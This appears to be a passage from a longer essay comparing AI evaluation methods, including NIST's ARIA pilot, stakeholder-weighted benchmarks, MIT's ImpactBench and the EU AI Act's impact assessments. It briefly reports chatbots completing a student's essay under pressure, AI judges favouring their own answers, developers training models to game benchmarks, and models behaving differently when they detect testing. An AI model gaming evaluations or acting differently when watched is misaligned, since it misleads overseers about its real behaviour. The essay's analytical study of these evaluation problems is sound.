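The main objection to systemic evaluation is that it comes late. By the time researchers can measure a system's effect on a society, the system is already in use and many other things have changed. Weidinger and colleagues would divide the layers of evaluation among several organisations. They argue that developers are best placed to test capabilities, and that companies deploying a system, governments and other public bodies should take more responsibility for the wider layers. This division is sensible, but the plan doesn't oblige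 anyone to accept it.

### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST, the American laboratory that ran the early speech tests, has tried to combine several kinds of evidence in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Mark Przybocki, who heads the division responsible, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe such complex systems. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

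The applications performed harmless tasks in place of riskier ones. A television guide had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing facts. NIST tested the applications with a fixed list of prompts, with people trying to make them fail, and with ordinary users. Annotators labelled the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

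NIST combined the results in a measurement tree, a method that *Branching Out* (2025) describes as a way to bring together evidence of different kinds. Individual questions are at the bottom of the tree and an overall risk score is at the top, so a reader can trace the overall score back to the answers behind it. NIST (2025) published three examples, in which 10 is the highest risk:

| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
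|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| People trying to make it fail | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns can't be compared with one another because each describes a different application and task. Within each column, the three tests gave different results. Fixed prompts made the television guide look safer than ordinary users found it, and the meal planner look much riskier.

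In the answers behind its score, ordinary users gave the television guide a perfect 0 for revealing spoilers but a middling 5 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. A benchmark that counted only spoilers would have rewarded an application that avoided them partly by telling people too little. ARIA could detect this because it also counts withholding permitted information as a failure.

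In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three results above it. A cautious regulator might want to report the worst result, but this lets a few odd prompts outweigh everything that people experienced. The meal planner's 6.30, for example, comes entirely from the fixed prompts, and NIST's list for that task had only eight, including one that asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better".

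The pilot also took a lot of human judgment. Seven annotators made 1,582 sets of annotations on 508 conversations. Before NIST calibrated their judgments, the annotators considered whether an application had broken its rules in 741 cases, and in 111 of those they could not tell.

ARIA is not a certification programme and cannot keep a bad system off the market. According to NIST's design document for the programme, the laboratory sets no thresholds and does not recommend one method over another. This restraint has a purpose, since a bank and a hospital may reasonably accept different risks, but it also leaves each organisation free to ignore the result.

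In March 2026, NIST still listed ARIA among its current research (NIST, 2026). In July it announced another platform, AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists the first areas as quantum science, genomics and public safety. As described, the platform is closer to the speech competitions of the 1980s than to ARIA's tests with ordinary users.

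### Benchmarks weighted by stakeholders' priorities

A benchmark with several metrics has to combine them, and its makers usually choose the weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes basing the weights on the preferences of people who have a stake in the result. It uses conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to estimate how much customers value each feature of a product. People choose between hypothetical options, such as a fast system that makes more mistakes and a slow one that makes fewer, and a statistician infers from their choices how much they value each feature.

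Each group's weights are then averaged:

weight of a metric = Σ (importance of group × that group's weight for the metric) / Σ importance of group

The invented court has to choose between its first model and a second one that wrongly flags fewer people but also catches fewer of the people who will miss court. Suppose defendants put 90% of the weight on avoiding wrongful flags and 10% on catching people who will miss court, while prosecutors weight the two equally.

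| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| People who come to court and avoid a flag | 82.9% | 91.4% |
| People who miss court and receive a flag | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Score if both groups count equally | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| Score if defendants count three times as much | 78.3 | 79.8 |

Which model is better depends on how much weight each group gets, which the surveys can't determine. Waggoner suggests basing the weights on population size or institutional priority, but these would give very different results for defendants and prosecutors, so someone with authority still has to decide on the weights.

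Waggoner's formula for how much a group cares about a metric also has a technical problem. It adds up the values the group places on each level of the metric, but these values have no natural zero, and statisticians often set them to sum to zero. Under that convention, every metric would score zero for every group. Market researchers usually take the difference between the values of the best and worst levels instead, which avoids the problem.

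Waggoner describes the contribution as theoretical, so there is no documented use to show what an ordinary score missed. The survey part is clearly feasible, since Dong and colleagues asked American welfare claimants and other people to make similar choices. Claimants cared less about speed than the others did, so a benchmark weighted by the general public's preferences would misrepresent them. The best argument for the method is that an ordinary average already has weights, and writing them down lets people challenge them.

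In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) proposes evaluating models without reaching a single verdict. Johnson's World Values Benchmark gives a model questions from an international survey of people's values, then compares the spread of its answers with the spread in each country. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, Google's older model PaLM was closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. The answers depended heavily on wording. Asking how important religion is could produce different answers from asking how unimportant it is, so Johnson averaged over several phrasings. This kind of evaluation helps people see whose values a model resembles, but by design it does not tell a buyer which model is better.

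### ImpactBench

The most ambitious recent attempt to widen what benchmarks measure is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland et al., 2026), a project led from the MIT Media Lab. It aims to test whether a chatbot's behaviour supports or undermines its user's well-being. It draws on 26 benchmarks, some from existing projects and some from experts who answered an open call.

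The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model turns each source into metrics, which are descriptions of one observable behaviour, and experts review them. There are 809 metrics. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, and 349 describe undesirable behaviour, such as undermining a user's friendships.
2. Another model writes three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version.
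3. A third model plays the user in a conversation of up to six turns. It has instructions to press the chatbot towards failure.
4. A fourth model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

Testing ten chatbots on six scenarios for each of 809 metrics produced 48,540 conversations. The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did best on privacy and security, and worst on learning, where they showed desirable behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time.

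In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a psychology paper. The chatbot first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it wrote a thesis, an outline and then the whole essay, which it described as "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent references. The chatbot would have scored well on an ordinary benchmark that graded the essay or checked for fabricated references, but neither kind would have recorded that the student had done none of the thinking.

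The percentages describe behaviour under pressure, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in ordinary use. Reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 70.9% of the conversations they examined. The gap between 68.7% and 53.1% doesn't prove that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful, because the two kinds of metric test different behaviours.

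### How far to trust an AI judge

When the same model judged 240 conversations three times, it reached the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. Nineteen outside experts also reviewed samples. On four metrics where several experts rated the same conversations, the AI judge agreed with the majority 83.3% of the time. Each expert saw nine conversations per metric, so this figure apparently represents 30 of 36 conversations, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

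A judge that makes mistakes can distort the averages in a predictable way. If it is wrong in a share e of cases, and equally often in both directions, then

true rate = (reported rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

If e is one sixth, the reported 68.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 78%, and the reported 53.1% to about 55%. Random mistakes pull every result towards 50%, so the difference between the two kinds of behaviour could be larger than reported. In practice, the judge's mistakes probably vary by metric. On one benchmark about interfering with users' plans, chatbots showed the undesirable behaviour in all 420 conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suspect that the scoring rules may partly explain this result and want to audit them.

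The experts didn't always agree with one another either, and they agreed least on whether a chatbot had helped a student learn step by step. They judged the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in 20 of 33 assessments and inadequate in 3, and were unsure in the other 10.

The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 5, were also among the ten chatbots tested. They came second and third for desirable behaviour, and models from their two developers took the top four places. Those companies may make better-behaved chatbots, but AI judges also often favour their own answers. Repeating the judging with a model from another developer would test for this bias.

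### Which traps ImpactBench escapes

ImpactBench partly avoids the framing trap because, unlike a list of exam questions, it includes a simulated user who argues, changes approach and reveals new facts. But in the Oxford study of medical chatbots, simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would do. ImpactBench also tests models through a developer's interface, without the memory, safeguards and special modes of the finished product, so a school that uses a chatbot with a tutoring mode may see quite different behaviour.

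It does better on the formalism trap. Users can read the conversations behind a score, and outsiders can propose new metrics, so the definition of good behaviour stays open to challenge. But contributors must justify a proposal with research or established expertise, which is easier for a psychologist than for a parent. The public results also compress a great deal into a letter grade, which is all that many parents will read. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* presents an "AI Nutrition Label" modelled on food labels, and one published comparison gives GPT-5.6 Luna an overall B− and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+.

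The portability trap remains because the scenarios cover few cultures and languages. The ripple effect trap also remains, because a six-turn conversation can show a chatbot inviting someone to depend on it, but not whether the person becomes dependent over the following year. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that they measure only stand-ins for effects on people.

ImpactBench doesn't address the solutionism trap at all. A school could use it to find out which of ten chatbots does the least homework for its pupils, but comparing chatbots won't show whether the school would be better off with none of them.

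Each conversation costs little once the system exists, and developers can test each new model in the same way. But if developers use the failures to improve their training, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest, a company could train its model to score well on these metrics without making it better for people. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and may behave differently as a result.

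### Impact assessments and the law

The alternatives discussed so far are voluntary, but legislators can make evaluation compulsory. The European Union has done so for systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk, including many used in welfare, hiring, policing and the courts.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout its life. The developer has to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer also has to reduce the risk that biased outputs will become new training data, which is one kind of ripple effect. The article sets no minimum accuracy and asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

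Article 27 deals with the setting. Before using most high-risk systems, a public body has to assess their effect on fundamental rights, and so do private companies that provide public services, lenders that score people's credit and insurers that price life or health cover. The assessment must describe:

- how, when and how often the organisation will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
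- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

Article 27 therefore requires much of what Selbst and colleagues found missing from fairness research. The organisation must report the results to the supervising authority, but it doesn't need the authority's permission to go ahead. The article also doesn't require it to consult the people affected.

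The Act originally set both duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, Article 15 would apply from 2 August 2028. On that timetable, no organisation has yet had to complete an Article 27 assessment, so there are no results by which to judge the requirement.

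Experience with similar rules is discouraging. New York City requires employers who use certain hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported finding only 18 audits on the websites of 391 employers. They could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the rule covers their software. Public bodies can be reluctant too. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards the Trump administration set for AI.

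Completing an assessment may not change what an organisation does. The longest record comes from environmental impact assessments, which many countries require before large building projects. Matthew Cashmore and colleagues reviewed the research in 2004 and concluded that these assessments had only a limited influence on whether projects were approved and how they were designed. They also found indirect benefits, such as what officials and the public learned from the process.

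Andrew Selbst, the first author of the paper on the abstraction traps, reached a similar view of algorithmic impact assessments in 2021. He argued that companies would tend to reshape the duty to carry them out to suit themselves, which would weaken its effect on their designs. But legislators could still learn from the records how developers make decisions, and write better rules later. This is a reasonable defence of assessments as a source of information, but it offers little to people harmed by badly designed systems in the meantime.

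Courts provide firmer evidence that law can stop a system. Dutch judges rejected SyRI without needing an impact assessment.

### How the methods compare

The ratings in this table are judgments from the cases above, not measurements.

| Method | Comparability between systems | Cost | Resistance to gaming | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | High | Low | Low once the questions are public | None |
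| Model cards and datasheets | Low, because developers leave out different parts | Low | Low | None |
| Fieldwork | Low | High | Fairly high, if the developer can't choose the sites | Only if managers act on it |
| Participatory evaluation | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Usually none |
| ARIA | Moderate within one task | High | Moderate | None |
| Stakeholder weights | High once the weights are fixed | Moderate | Low, if the metrics beneath are easy to game | None |
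| ImpactBench | High | Low per model | Low to moderate | None |
| Impact assessment under Article 27 | Low | Moderate | Low | None directly, though a regulator may intervene |

Evaluations that make systems easier to compare tend to be less realistic. ImpactBench can compare ten chatbots because it uses a fixed scenario, but a real user would have said something different to each one. Beede and colleagues learned how actual nurses worked, but the clinics were so particular that a rival's software would have needed its own study. ARIA aimed for both comparability and realism by giving different people the same task, which required a large amount of annotation for a few simple applications.

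How well an evaluation resists gaming depends less on the method than on who controls it. A developer can train a model to pass ImpactBench, choose which parts of a model card to complete, or pick a friendly clinic for a field trial. All of these are harder if an outsider chooses the test and keeps some of it secret. Independent tests do exist, including ImpactBench, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors the companies select. But independent testers rarely see a product before its release, when stopping it would be easiest.

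None of the methods can stop a deployment unless someone has agreed to be bound by the result. Smart Check ended because an elected official had promised a fair system and would have had to defend a biased one. A court could make a similar commitment by stating in its contract with a supplier that it will use a risk score only if a trial of the score keeps needless detentions below a figure both sides have agreed in advance. Defendants' representatives could vote on that figure. The condition would be easy to write, and it would prevent the court from using a score that failed the trial, whereas an Article 27 assessment has no such consequence.
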